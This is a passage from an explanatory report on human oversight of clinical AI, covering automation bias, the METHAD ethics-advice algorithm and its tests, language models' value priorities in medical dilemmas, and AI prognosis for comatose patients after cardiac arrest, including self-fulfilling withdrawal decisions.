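The number of errors is misleading when one kind is much worse than the other, as with missed cancers and false alarms. If the 85-year-old man's doctor wrongly overrules a recommendation to withdraw the ventilator, the doctor can reconsider the next week, but wrongly agreeing can't be undone.

Use the earlier illustrative figures, in which the system has a 15% chance of being wrong, a mistaken withdrawal does 100 points of harm, and each needless day on the ventilator does half a point. Suppose the doctor is no better than the heart-sound participants and overrules 58% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. The results would be:

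| | System alone | With the doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistaken withdrawal | 15% | 6.3% |
| Chance of a needless extra week of treatment | 0% | 17% |
| Chance of any error | 15% | 23.3% |
| Expected harm | 15 points | 6.9 points |

A doctor's review raises the error rate by 50% but cuts the expected harm by more than half. It is worthwhile as long as the combined burden of the delay and the doctor's time is less than eight points.

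This works only because the doctor in the example can veto a withdrawal but cannot order one. If the system recommended continuing treatment and the doctor wrongly overruled it, the doctor's mistake would be irreversible. A hospital could therefore let any single reviewer block an irreversible step, but require a second opinion before a doctor takes such a step against the system's advice.

The benefit also depends entirely on the 58%, because a doctor who approves every recommendation prevents no mistaken withdrawals. Automation bias is therefore more dangerous than excessive scepticism when decisions are irreversible, though sceptical reviewers could still keep many patients on treatment they would not have wanted.

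### Time, skill and blame

van Voorst (2024), in *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, draws on discussions with 121 doctors and nurses who work with algorithms. Hospitals often expect AI to save time, which can leave staff with less time to check it. Van Voorst cites a study of judges who were supposed to read each case file and compare their own conclusion with the software's recommendation. Under time pressure, they often followed the recommendation without reading the file. The technology also creates new work, such as filling in forms and investigating false alarms, and some doctors have seen so many false alarms that they deliberately ignore them.

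Reviewing a case from g-AMIE took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. This saves a useful amount of time, but the doctors found reading and editing the notes hard work, probably in part because the notes were longer than those the human interviewers wrote.

Supervising an accurate system is also difficult because doctors have to stay alert for rare errors. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases and a doctor reviews 50 cases a day, the doctor meets one error every four days on average. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that relying on this vigilance is unsafe.

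Reviewers may also lose the skills that qualify them to review. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 colonoscopy study that raised this concern about endoscopists who had worked with AI. Van Voorst is more worried about younger doctors. An experienced physician can compare the system's answer with an impression formed over years of examining patients, but a doctor who trained with the system may have no independent impression. Letting a system decide more cases today could therefore raise pH in the deferral rule for the cases the system defers ten years from now. Cognitive forcing may be worth keeping for this reason. It did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound study and takes some extra time, but it gives doctors practice because they make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

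When a doctor reviews an AI system's decision and it goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the doctor. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, physicians may be held responsible because they make the final decision and are expected to verify the output, although hospitals and developers can share liability. A professor in Van Voorst's discussions asked whether anyone expects weather forecasters to understand the algorithm behind a forecast, or holds them responsible when the forecast is wrong.

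The comparison is too generous to doctors in one respect, since a doctor can examine the patient and reject the advice. But it is unreasonable to blame a doctor for missing a malfunction that most colleagues would also have missed. In the heart-sound study, 30 of the 48 participants did not report the decline even when asked. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share accountability because they can see patterns across many patients. A doctor could still be responsible for ignoring evidence plainly visible in a particular case.

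### Interfaces, selective review, training and audit

A better interface could make errors easier to see. Schlicker and colleagues suggest showing uncertainty or explanations, and *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" along with set procedures for overriding a system. Van Voorst is sceptical, citing an article in The Lancet Digital Health which argued that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions. Showing the original evidence, as g-AMIE's transcript does, seems safer, but it isn't always enough. It wasn't enough for the heart-sound participants, who could replay every recording as often as they liked.

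Another approach is to ask doctors to review fewer cases. Law professor Nicholson Price wants developers to test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight, and wants experts to check random samples once it is in use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Price argues that systems that rely less on overstretched clinicians could extend care to more people. Alternatively, the system can select cases for review. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

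Reviewing only the cases an AI system flags gives doctors more time for the cases that need it, but an overconfident system will not flag the right ones. Spot checks after the fact are a reasonable way to supervise repeat prescriptions for hay fever tablets, but not withdrawals of life support.

Training might also help. Vedadi and colleagues expect reviewers to do better once they are familiar with the system. A cardiologist told Van Voorst that colleagues attend AI courses in large numbers, but as a formality, while thinking about their next patient. Practising on cases with known errors would probably be more useful than a general course on how algorithms work. Reviewers also need to know what their job is. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price distinguishes double-checking results for accuracy from other tasks a doctor in the loop might have, and calls for monitoring how well the human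 and the AI perform together.

A hospital can measure that performance directly. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) responds to the heart-sound study by proposing that organisations insert known errors into reviewers' work, count how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. To estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital would need about 90 inserted errors, which it could spread over many reviewers. It should also count how many correct answers reviewers overrule, or it will reward people who reject everything. Tests of life-support decisions would have to use simulated patients, because a missed error could kill somebody.

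Hospitals can also look for malfunctions without relying on any one doctor to notice them. The simplest method is to track how often a system reports a problem, but this would have failed in the heart-sound study. By the study's counts of false positives and false negatives, the system called six of the first ten recordings abnormal, then seven, six and five, so the rate looked almost normal even when every answer was wrong. Recording each doctor's opinion before showing the system's advice would have worked much better. If doctors are right 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, they would have disagreed with the system in 44% of cases, up from 26%, when its reliability fell to 60%. A department that pooled 100 cases could see that change clearly, even if none of its doctors had noticed a problem.

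## METHAD: an algorithm that gives advice on ethical dilemmas

METHAD, short for Medical Ethical Advisor, is an ethical algorithm, a program that recommends what ought to be done when values conflict. It addresses questions that no test can settle, such as whether doctors should stop a child's chemotherapy because the parents cannot bear to watch the side effects. By contrast, when a doctor and an AI system disagree about a heart sound, further tests can usually show who was right. Meier and colleagues built METHAD at the Technical University of Munich and published it in 2022 as a proof of concept.

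METHAD's developers knew of only one earlier program of this kind, MedEthEx. Its makers, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), argued in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that researchers should try to compute ethics, partly to prevent harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines. MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment and staff must either accept the refusal or challenge it. It never got past testing. METHAD handles a much wider range of cases, from abortion to the withdrawal of life support.

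### What the user enters

METHAD judges one proposed treatment at a time. Staff answer questions about it, preferably together with the patient, and their answers supply about twenty inputs. The first questions cover the patient's present condition and how the patient would probably fare without the treatment. The rest follow three of the four principles of medical ethics:

- For beneficence, the user estimates how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how likely each effect is. A slider records which of the two matters more to the patient.
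- For non-maleficence, the user estimates how much the treatment could shorten or worsen the patient's life, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.
- For autonomy, the user rates the patient's decision-making capacity on a four-step scale and enters the patient's wishes, any advance directive and the surrogate's recommendation. The user also rates how well the directive fits the situation and how well the surrogate knows what the patient wants.

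If nobody knows the patient's wishes, METHAD should rely on beneficence and non-maleficence alone. The program leaves out justice because countries disagree about how to distribute care fairly. Users therefore have to judge separately whether a treatment costs too much or whether another patient needs the bed.

For the 85-year-old man on the ventilator, the proposed treatment would be continued ventilation. His doctors would enter that he has no capacity and no directive, and would rate how well his daughter knows his wishes. They would also have to guess his future quality of life. Meier and colleagues warn that outsiders often underestimate how people with disabilities rate their own lives. If his doctors made that mistake, it would push the score towards withdrawal.

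### From the inputs to a score

METHAD combines these entries with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes joined by connections. Its 21 nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, or for concepts, such as autonomy. Each of the 54 connections has a positive weight if one node should raise the other's value and a negative weight if it should lower it.

Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of the connections and adds up the results. An S-shaped function then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which the node passes on. The program repeats this until the numbers stop changing. It then reads the recommendation from an output node, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 means strongly in favour.

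One of the published examples is a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. A toy version with invented weights shows how the calculation works. Suppose that only two nodes feed the output: medical benefit, with a weight of 2, and competent refusal, with a weight of −4. If x is the weighted total, a common S-shaped function gives:

**output = 1 / (1 + e^−x)**

The benefit is large, so its node has a value of 0.9. Before the refusal has any effect, x is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the output is 0.86, which strongly favours treatment. The refusal takes longer to have an effect because the patient's capacity must first raise the autonomy node, which then raises the node for following the patient's preference. Once the refusal node reaches 0.95, x falls to 1.8 − 3.8 = −2 and the output settles at 0.12, which advises against treatment.

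The real program behaved similarly. Its chart for this case shows an initial spike in favour of treatment, then a recommendation against it.

### Training on 69 published cases

METHAD learned its weights from examples. Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from casebooks and textbooks, entered the details of each, and labeled it with the recommendation METHAD should learn to give. Cases that had gone before ethics committees seemed to them the best source, although they accept that committees' decisions are not objectively right. They rejected court judgments because what is legal isn't always ethical, and public surveys because these cannot convey enough detail about a patient.

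When a book gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a committee would most likely make. METHAD therefore learned to imitate committees' decisions and, in some cases, the team's predictions of those decisions.

A genetic algorithm found the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose outputs come closest to the labels, and combines them into new sets with occasional random changes. It repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving. The researchers also added variations of the original cases with a single detail changed, so that the algorithm could learn how much that detail mattered.

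METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, so an ethicist can inspect every connection and object if, for example, the map gives a patient's wishes less weight when the patient has greater decision-making capacity. A deep neural network would have needed far more cases, and nobody could have interpreted its individual nodes.

### Agreement with ethicists in the 2022 tests

The researchers trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. They trained ten models for each split because genetic algorithms involve chance. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to treat. METHAD's recommendations matched the labels in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

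| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
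| All | 69 | 75% |

The mental health figure is worse than chance, but three cases are too few to tell much about the method. The result for futile treatment is more worrying, because METHAD did little better than chance on disputes that doctors and families often take to ethics committees. Even the overall figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Agreement is also a crude measure. Scores of 0.45 from METHAD and 0.6 from the ethicists count as a disagreement, although both are close to neutral, while scores of 0.55 and 1.0 count as an agreement.

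It would help to know how often a second group of ethicists would have agreed with the labels. If they agreed 95% of the time, METHAD's 75% would be poor, but if they agreed 75% of the time, METHAD would be about as good as another ethicist.

The test also cannot show that METHAD should ever act without review. The ethicists' answers define what counts as right, so the chance of error after human review (pH in the deferral rule) is zero, and METHAD could at best match the ethicists.

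### Competent patients who refuse treatment

Early versions of METHAD scored treatment too highly when a competent patient had refused it. In cases such as a Jehovah's Witness declining a blood transfusion, the scores were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' labels. If the label was 0, a score of 0.6 would amount to advising clinicians to treat the patient by force.

This bias comes from the training cases. In many of them, the right choice was a treatment likely to add years of good life with few side effects, so the algorithm learned to give these benefits a lot of weight. Too few cases included a refusal that outweighed them. The toy version shows the same bias if the weight of a refusal is −1.5 instead of −4. Its output then settles at 0.59, just above the cut-off for treatment.

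Meier and colleagues reduced the bias by adding variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor. The 92% agreement on refusals was presumably measured after this correction. But METHAD still weighs a refusal against the benefits of treatment, so it could recommend overriding it if the benefit was large enough or the case was unlike those in its training data.

As with the deferral rule, it would be safer for the program to check first for a competent refusal and let no score outweigh it. Meier and colleagues decided against building the whole system from rules because real cases are rarely clear-cut and the list of rules would become long and convoluted. A single rule for competent refusals would avoid both problems. Meier and colleagues also think overriding a patient's decision can occasionally be justified, and a program could send possible exceptions to an ethics committee.

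*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults that already combines rules with machine learning in this way. It gives a positive or negative answer only when a trained model and a set of expert rules agree. If they disagree, or if the rules call for an expert, a senior psychiatrist sees the patient. The tool produces no confidence score, so escalation does not depend on how well such a score is calibrated. An algorithm for ethical dilemmas could escalate cases in the same way, although its rules would be more controversial.

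### What the score measures

A METHAD score of 0.95 means that the algorithm strongly favours treatment, not that its recommendation has a 95% chance of being right. Suppose ethicists label a case 0.6 because they lean slightly towards treatment. A program that copied their judgement perfectly would also give 0.6, even though it would match them every time. METHAD can strongly favour treatment and still be wrong, for example when a large benefit obscures the importance of a refusal.

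The deferral rule needs a probability of error, which a hospital could not get by subtracting METHAD's score from one. It would have to collect many cases with scores in a given range, such as 0.9 to 1, and count how often ethicists agreed with METHAD. With 69 cases spread over the whole scale, each range would contain only a few. Even with many more cases, the hospital would learn only the chance that ethicists agree with METHAD, not the chance that METHAD is morally right.

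Scores near 0.5 are more useful because, according to Meier and colleagues, they point to borderline cases that may need greater scrutiny. On unseen cases, METHAD's scores differed from the labels by 0.23 on average, so any score between about 0.27 and 0.73 could easily be on the wrong side of the 0.5 cut-off. A hospital could escalate every case in that range, but it should not assume that cases outside it are safe.

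A score of 0.5 can also mean either that considerations conflict or that none have been established. In the toy version, a large benefit (0.9) and a partly established refusal (0.45) cancel out to give 0.5, and the score is the same when both are zero. An ethics committee might help with the conflict in the first case. In the second, the doctors have nothing to weigh yet and should find out more about the patient. The user can tell these cases apart because the map shows the value of each node.

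Hildt considers the cut-off of 0.5 arbitrary, and it is a poor choice for irreversible decisions. If continuing the man's ventilation scored 0.48, METHAD would in effect recommend withdrawing it. Wrongly continuing for another day would harm him much less than wrongly withdrawing, so the cut-off for withdrawal should be far lower.

### No input for urgency or reversibility

None of the inputs that Meier and colleagues describe records how urgent the decision is. The closest is the patient's expected course without the treatment, which doesn't measure how much harm a day's delay would do. A slowly growing cancer and a severe infection may both be fatal without treatment, but only the patient with the infection may be unable to wait for an ethics committee.

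METHAD also does not account for whether doctors could undo a harm, although it does account for the harm's size and likelihood. If a drug and an amputation were equally likely to reduce a patient's quality of life by the same amount, METHAD would score them the same, even though doctors can stop the drug but cannot undo the amputation.

The output is equally limited, because it only indicates how strongly to favour one treatment. METHAD cannot suggest waiting for the man's daughter or trying another week of ventilation unless a user thinks of that option and enters it as the proposed treatment. It could help estimate the size of a harm, but a person would have to judge how long the decision can wait and whether to defer it.

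### Supervised use, with a possible exception for emergencies

Meier and colleagues do not intend METHAD to work without supervision in the foreseeable future, and they want people to be able to override or appeal its recommendations. Meier told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, that the team never set out to make a product to replace human decisions. The researchers concluded that machine intelligence was not yet sophisticated enough for them to risk using it to judge real patients' cases.

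On their project website, Meier, Hein and colleagues propose two more modest uses for METHAD: helping to train medical students and ethicists, and giving patients and relatives informal guidance on cases not considered important or controversial enough for an ethics committee. Teaching seems safer because no patient depends on the answer. A student who disagrees with a score can also discuss it with a teacher, while a daughter who sees a score of 0.2 for the treatment she wants for her father may have nobody to ask about it.

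They also suggest that AI systems might one day replace human ethical judgement in some settings, such as emergencies that require more decisions than people can make. The deferral rule supports this in principle. If the only available doctor has 40 patients, waiting for a review may do more harm than acting on an imperfect recommendation.

METHAD would be a bad fit for an emergency in which 40 patients need ten ventilators. The main question would be who should get one, which is a question of justice, the principle METHAD omits. The program judges each patient separately, so it could recommend ventilation for all 40. Staff would also have to enter about 800 answers. An emergency system would need a rule for allocating scarce treatment, which a hospital or government should agree on and publish in advance, while there is time to debate it.

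### Explanations and authority

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, object that knowing how a program weighed its principles doesn't explain why it weighed them that way. Their example is a 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during a hospital stay. He clearly understood his situation. The nurses were distressed both by the risk to his health and by the thought of giving him the drugs by force.

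A clinical ethicist helped the nurses by comparing the patient's case with others. Forcing a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient can be right. But this patient would have needed the drugs twice a day indefinitely, so they could only benefit him in the long term if he cooperated. The nurses could then explain the decision to his family and their colleagues.

The nurses could have learned from METHAD that autonomy outweighed beneficence. Byrnes and Robinson object that this is like saying a football team won because it scored more points. The objection is a good one, especially as none of the inputs described for METHAD would record that the treatment has to be repeated against the patient's will. It is weaker against a language model, which can write out an argument like the ethicist's, though that argument may not be what produced the model's recommendation.

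Their other objection concerns how much authority the algorithm's recommendations should have. Clinicians gain little by asking for a recommendation if they may ignore it whenever they disagree, but if they have to follow it, nobody can stop a mistaken one from harming a patient.

A recommendation can still be useful without being binding. A hospital could require the team to write down its own view first and to call an ethicist if METHAD disagreed. This would catch some of the team's mistakes, but it would not help a team too divided to write down a view. Agreement could also give false reassurance, so the hospital should still require human review of decisions to withdraw life support when METHAD and the team agree.

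### Moral judgements without an agreed answer

METHAD's labels treat each dilemma as having a settled answer, but people are often unsure what they think. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Six were unsure of some of their judgements or said more information might change them, and four changed their opinions during the interview. Half judged at least some of the patients' features using thresholds or other non-linear rules, which a simple weighted sum cannot reproduce.

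These were lay people, and trained ethicists may be more consistent. But if an ethicist labels a case 0.8 and would label it 0.4 after another conversation, the label is a weak standard for judging a program. The labels would be more informative if several ethicists scored each case separately and METHAD learned how much they disagreed. It could then recommend escalation when their scores differed widely. Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted cautious use with significant human oversight.

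The principles may mean different things to different people. Hildt praises METHAD's openness about which factors affect its output, but considers its concepts poorly defined. A user who reads that the patient's "best interest" was decisive may understand that term differently from the team in Munich. Hildt also argues that people give up some autonomy when they let a program make value judgements for them.

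Some critics would start from a different theory. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares METHAD with the ADC model, which bases a moral judgement on the agent, the deed and its consequences. Meier and colleagues accept that their choice of principles is a limitation, and advise against using METHAD where people would not consider these principles suitable guidance.

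### Empathy, context and access

In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (2023), Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues collected the reasons that 44 publications gave for and against AI tools for this purpose, including METHAD and programs that predict patients' wishes. Critics doubt that a program can act with empathy or grasp the context of a case. They also fear that it could reproduce biases in its training data, or that a hospital might tune it to save money. Clinicians who rely on it may get less practice with difficult cases and become less sensitive to ethical problems.

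The main practical argument for METHAD is that software can be used on any computer, including in small hospitals and primary care practices, which often lack the ethics service that a large hospital may have. Supporters also hope it will relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding. Critics expect it to add to that burden when it disagrees with a relative who was already unsure.

Only one of the 44 publications was based on empirical research, so most of these hopes and fears are still predictions. Experiments could test several of them. For example, researchers could give relatives a hypothetical case with and without a program's advice and measure how stressed and certain they feel. Such an experiment could not determine whether a program should be involved at all in a decision about a dying parent, because that is partly a question of values.

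Meier and colleagues replied to their critics in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the commentaries into criticisms of how they developed METHAD and the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. They had already conceded much of the criticism in their original paper. There they accept that METHAD will be more opaque than a good discussion among ethicists and will miss unusual details, and they ask whether empathy should guide such decisions instead of cold calculation. They can answer the charge that METHAD reflects one set of values by noting that a hospital may add, remove or change nodes to suit local culture and law.

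### Language models as ethics advisers

Clinicians can now get ethical advice from AI without using a program built for that purpose. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* quotes the ethicist Craig Klugman, who wants hospitals to tell staff that AI is no substitute for a human ethics consultant. When Klugman asked Google's Gemini whether it could conduct an ethics consultation, it replied that it could not do so in a hospital.

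Language models readily choose between options when given different instructions. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) told 12 models to answer 50 clinical dilemmas as an experienced physician advising a patient. Each dilemma had two options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging the patient. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians edited and checked them. The researchers gave each model every case ten times and also asked 20 physicians to choose.

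The physicians disagreed a great deal. The median case split them about 14 to six, so two physicians picked at random would agree on it only 56% of the time. In 21 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. But each model almost always gave the same answer when asked about the same case again. The typical model did so at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and no model varied its answers significantly more on the cases that divided the physicians.

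This consistency was not due to the wording of the cases. When Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the cases for three of the models, fewer than 9% of the choices changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the original text and 23% when they reversed the values at stake.

The researchers then worked out which principles each model favoured. For each principle, an option scores +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The difference between the two options is Δ, and the analysis finds the weights w that best fit the choices:

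**log-odds of choosing the first option = wA × ΔA + wB × ΔB + wN × ΔN + wJ × ΔJ**

The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. For example, a model that keeps choosing involuntary treatment over discharge will get a low weight for autonomy. METHAD's genetic algorithm also inferred weights from existing decisions. METHAD uses them to recommend what to do in new cases, whereas Chandak and colleagues use them to find out what a model or physician prioritizes.

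When the researchers converted the weights into shares, autonomy made up 44% of the total for the physicians as a group, but only 6% to 13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other nine models were within the normal range for individual physicians. The physicians' 44% isn't necessarily the correct share, and a panel of 20 physicians from elsewhere might give a different one. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may also differ. But a model that gives autonomy as little weight as those three did could repeat METHAD's early mistake and advise overriding a competent patient's refusal.

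The effect would also be larger than that of one doctor with unusual views, because a patient can get a second opinion from another doctor, whereas every patient in a hospital may get advice from the same model. Chandak and colleagues warn that this could replace the variety of views among clinicians with a single set of priorities. A hospital could run the same test on a model before buying it and reject one that gives too little weight to patients' wishes.

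These results suggest that asking a model the same question several times, a common way to estimate its confidence, would fail for ethical dilemmas. A hospital that escalated only the cases where the model's answers varied would miss many that deeply divide physicians. The models usually discuss the competing values before recommending an option, so a clinician should read the whole answer.

A hospital could instead give each case to several models from different companies and escalate it when they disagree. The 12 models differed in their priorities about as much as physicians do, which makes this more promising than asking one model repeatedly. Researchers would first need to check that the models disagree on the same cases as physicians, and the hospital would still need a human to review irreversible decisions even when all the models agree.

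## Withdrawing life support from a patient who cannot speak

METHAD's users must enter a patient's prognosis and what the patient would want. When the patient is in a coma, nobody knows either with certainty, and researchers are building AI systems to predict both.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient, Hans, who has a cardiac arrest at 62. Rescuers restart his heart, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he stays in a coma on life support. Over the next few days, tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors expect that if he ever wakes, he will have a prolonged disorder of consciousness and a very poor quality of life. The doctors and his family decide to withdraw life support, and Hans dies.

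According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, withdrawing life support after a poor prognosis is the most common cause of death among patients like Hans. Withdrawing his would be a mistake if he would have recovered to a life he valued, or would have wanted to take a small chance on such a recovery.

### Predicting whether he will wake

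European guidelines, revised in 2025, tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before judging an unconscious patient's prognosis. As *The neurological phoenix* summarises them, doctors must also rule out other causes of unresponsiveness, such as sedatives, low body temperature and infection. A poor outcome is then likely if the patient has at least two of these signs:

- The pupils do not react to light and the eyes do not blink when touched.
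- The brain's surface does not respond when doctors stimulate a nerve in each arm.
- An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, is almost flat or shows bursts separated by near silence.
- The blood contains a high or rising level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release.
- The body jerks continuously for 30 minutes or more within the first 72 hours.
- A brain scan shows extensive damage.

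A false positive here is a patient who recovers after a test predicted he wouldn't. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that most studies found a false positive rate of 0% for several of these signs. But if only 100 patients in such a study recovered, the true rate could still be about 3%. The signs also miss many patients. Only about 20% of those with a poor outcome have lost both eye reflexes, so many patients have fewer than two signs and their prognosis stays uncertain.

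Waiting lets sedatives wear off and gives patients time to wake. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of the 620 who regained consciousness and left hospital alive, half woke within 47 hours, but a quarter took more than 91 hours. Doctors withdrew life support from other patients because of a poor neurological prognosis, and for a quarter of these patients they did so within 37 hours. Fewer than half of the 620 had woken by that point.

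AI models could provide an earlier answer. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* describes neural networks that divide a five-minute EEG into fragments, estimate the probability of a good outcome from each and average the results. Twelve hours after cardiac arrest, the networks identified 58% of the patients who did badly, with no false positives. The worst EEG patterns that doctors look for are present in about 50% of such patients at that stage. The improvement therefore seems modest, although the two figures come from different studies.

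The networks also identified 48% of the patients who did well, while wrongly predicting a good outcome for 5% of those who did badly. That error would usually mean a few extra days of treatment. An AI system could therefore be accurate enough to warn against early withdrawal long before it was accurate enough to recommend it.

Researchers now have more data, including the I-CARE collection of EEGs from seven hospitals in the United States and Europe, which a public competition used in 2023 to compare prediction methods. *Robust EEG Characteristics for Predicting Neurological Recovery from Coma After Cardiac Arrest*, which grew out of that competition, found that low-frequency connectivity between brain regions was among the most informative features. *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest*, a review of the wider field, describes the models' accuracy as relatively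 satisfactory but warns about unrepresentative data and unreliable validation. The hardest validation problem is that doctors act on the predictions, and more data of the same kind would not solve it.

### How a prediction can make itself come true

If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient dies and the model appears to have been right. Mertens and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They think withdrawing Hans's treatment can be highly reasonable, but if his prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

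Suppose a model assesses 200 patients and predicts that 100 of them will not recover. With continued treatment, ten of those 100 would in fact recover, and so would 60 of the other 100. What the hospital observes depends on how often its doctors follow the model (assume for simplicity that they choose patients at random):

| | Doctors continue treating all 100 | Doctors withdraw from 80 | Doctors withdraw from all 100 |
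|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries the model failed to predict | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apparent share of wrong predictions | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 14% (10 of 70) | 3% (2 of 62) | 0% (0 of 60) |
| Deaths of patients who would have recovered | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The model is equally accurate in every column, but it looks better the more its predictions influence the doctors. When they follow it every time, its record is perfect, but ten patients have died unnecessarily. A hospital that checked the model's calibration against its own records would find nothing wrong. A new model trained on those records would learn that patients like these ten always die, so it would be more confident and defer less often.

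Excluding patients whose life support was withdrawn doesn't solve the problem, because doctors withdraw it from the patients who look worst, so those who remain are not typical. Assuming that the excluded patients would have recovered doesn't solve it either. In Elmer and colleagues' data, 26% of patients had a good outcome, but the figure would have been 86% if everyone who died with an uncertain prognosis had recovered instead. The true figure is between these, but that range is too wide to check a model against.

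To narrow it, Elmer and colleagues asked 38 international experts to review the 1,431 patients with uncertain outcomes. Of these, 867 had died after withdrawal for a poor neurological prognosis and 564 from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts saw each patient's scans and EEGs and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued treatment.

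| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | All the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, 63.8% of these patients "were believed to have had a chance of recovery", but this means only that at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. The typical estimate was below 1%, and only 18 patients got an estimate of at least 10% from every expert. But for nearly half of the patients, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was at least 1%.

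The experts may also be wrong. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where mistaken prognoses go unnoticed because patients die after life support is withdrawn. They recognised all 30 patients in a test set who had recovered, but the test was easy because the files included information up to discharge.

Some evidence suggests that careful doctors make few of these mistakes. At the hospital in *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, doctors usually observed patients for at least seven days. They kept treating some patients despite poor findings, and long-term follow-up of those discharged in a coma or unresponsive found no unexpected late recovery. This is reassuring, although these patients may have differed from those who died after withdrawal. Studies from places where doctors rarely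 withdraw life support are also useful, though Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* reports that the European criteria had a near-zero false positive rate in several studies in Europe and Asia.

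A new AI model should pass the same kind of test before it influences a withdrawal. Until it does, nobody knows pA, the model's chance of being wrong. Deferring to a doctor does not fully solve this, because doctors also cannot see whether a patient would have recovered if life support had continued. Each death after a withdrawal seems to confirm that the prognosis was poor, so a doctor and a model can be too pessimistic in the same way.

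Separating the prediction of a patient's recovery from the decision to withdraw life support can help. In the trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received assesses the prognosis at 72 hours but makes no recommendation about withdrawal. The protocol does not allow doctors to withdraw treatment before that assessment solely because they expect a poor recovery. A hospital could similarly record an AI model's early predictions of a poor outcome and hide them from the treating doctors until the assessment. The predictions could not then cause an early withdrawal, and the hospital could count how many of those patients woke before the assessment.

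### How well relatives know what he would want

A 5% chance of waking may be enough for one person to want life support continued, but not for another. Elmer and colleagues accept that relatives can rightly choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life. In many countries, the surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen.

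Researchers test surrogates by separately giving people and their relatives the same hypothetical case and comparing their answers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong about a third of the time, which is the lower end of the range given earlier.

One reason may be that people project their own preferences onto the patient. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 6,000 people advised surrogates for an unconscious 85-year-old. Respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. About 40% recommended it for a patient with normal cognition, but only 22% for a patient with dementia. Dementia lowered support by 19 percentage points even when the patient had an advance directive asking for treatment.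 The cases did not state the patient's chance of survival, and none of the respondents was deciding about a real relative. These figures may therefore not carry over to a hospital, but it is still worrying that so many people would set aside a written request.

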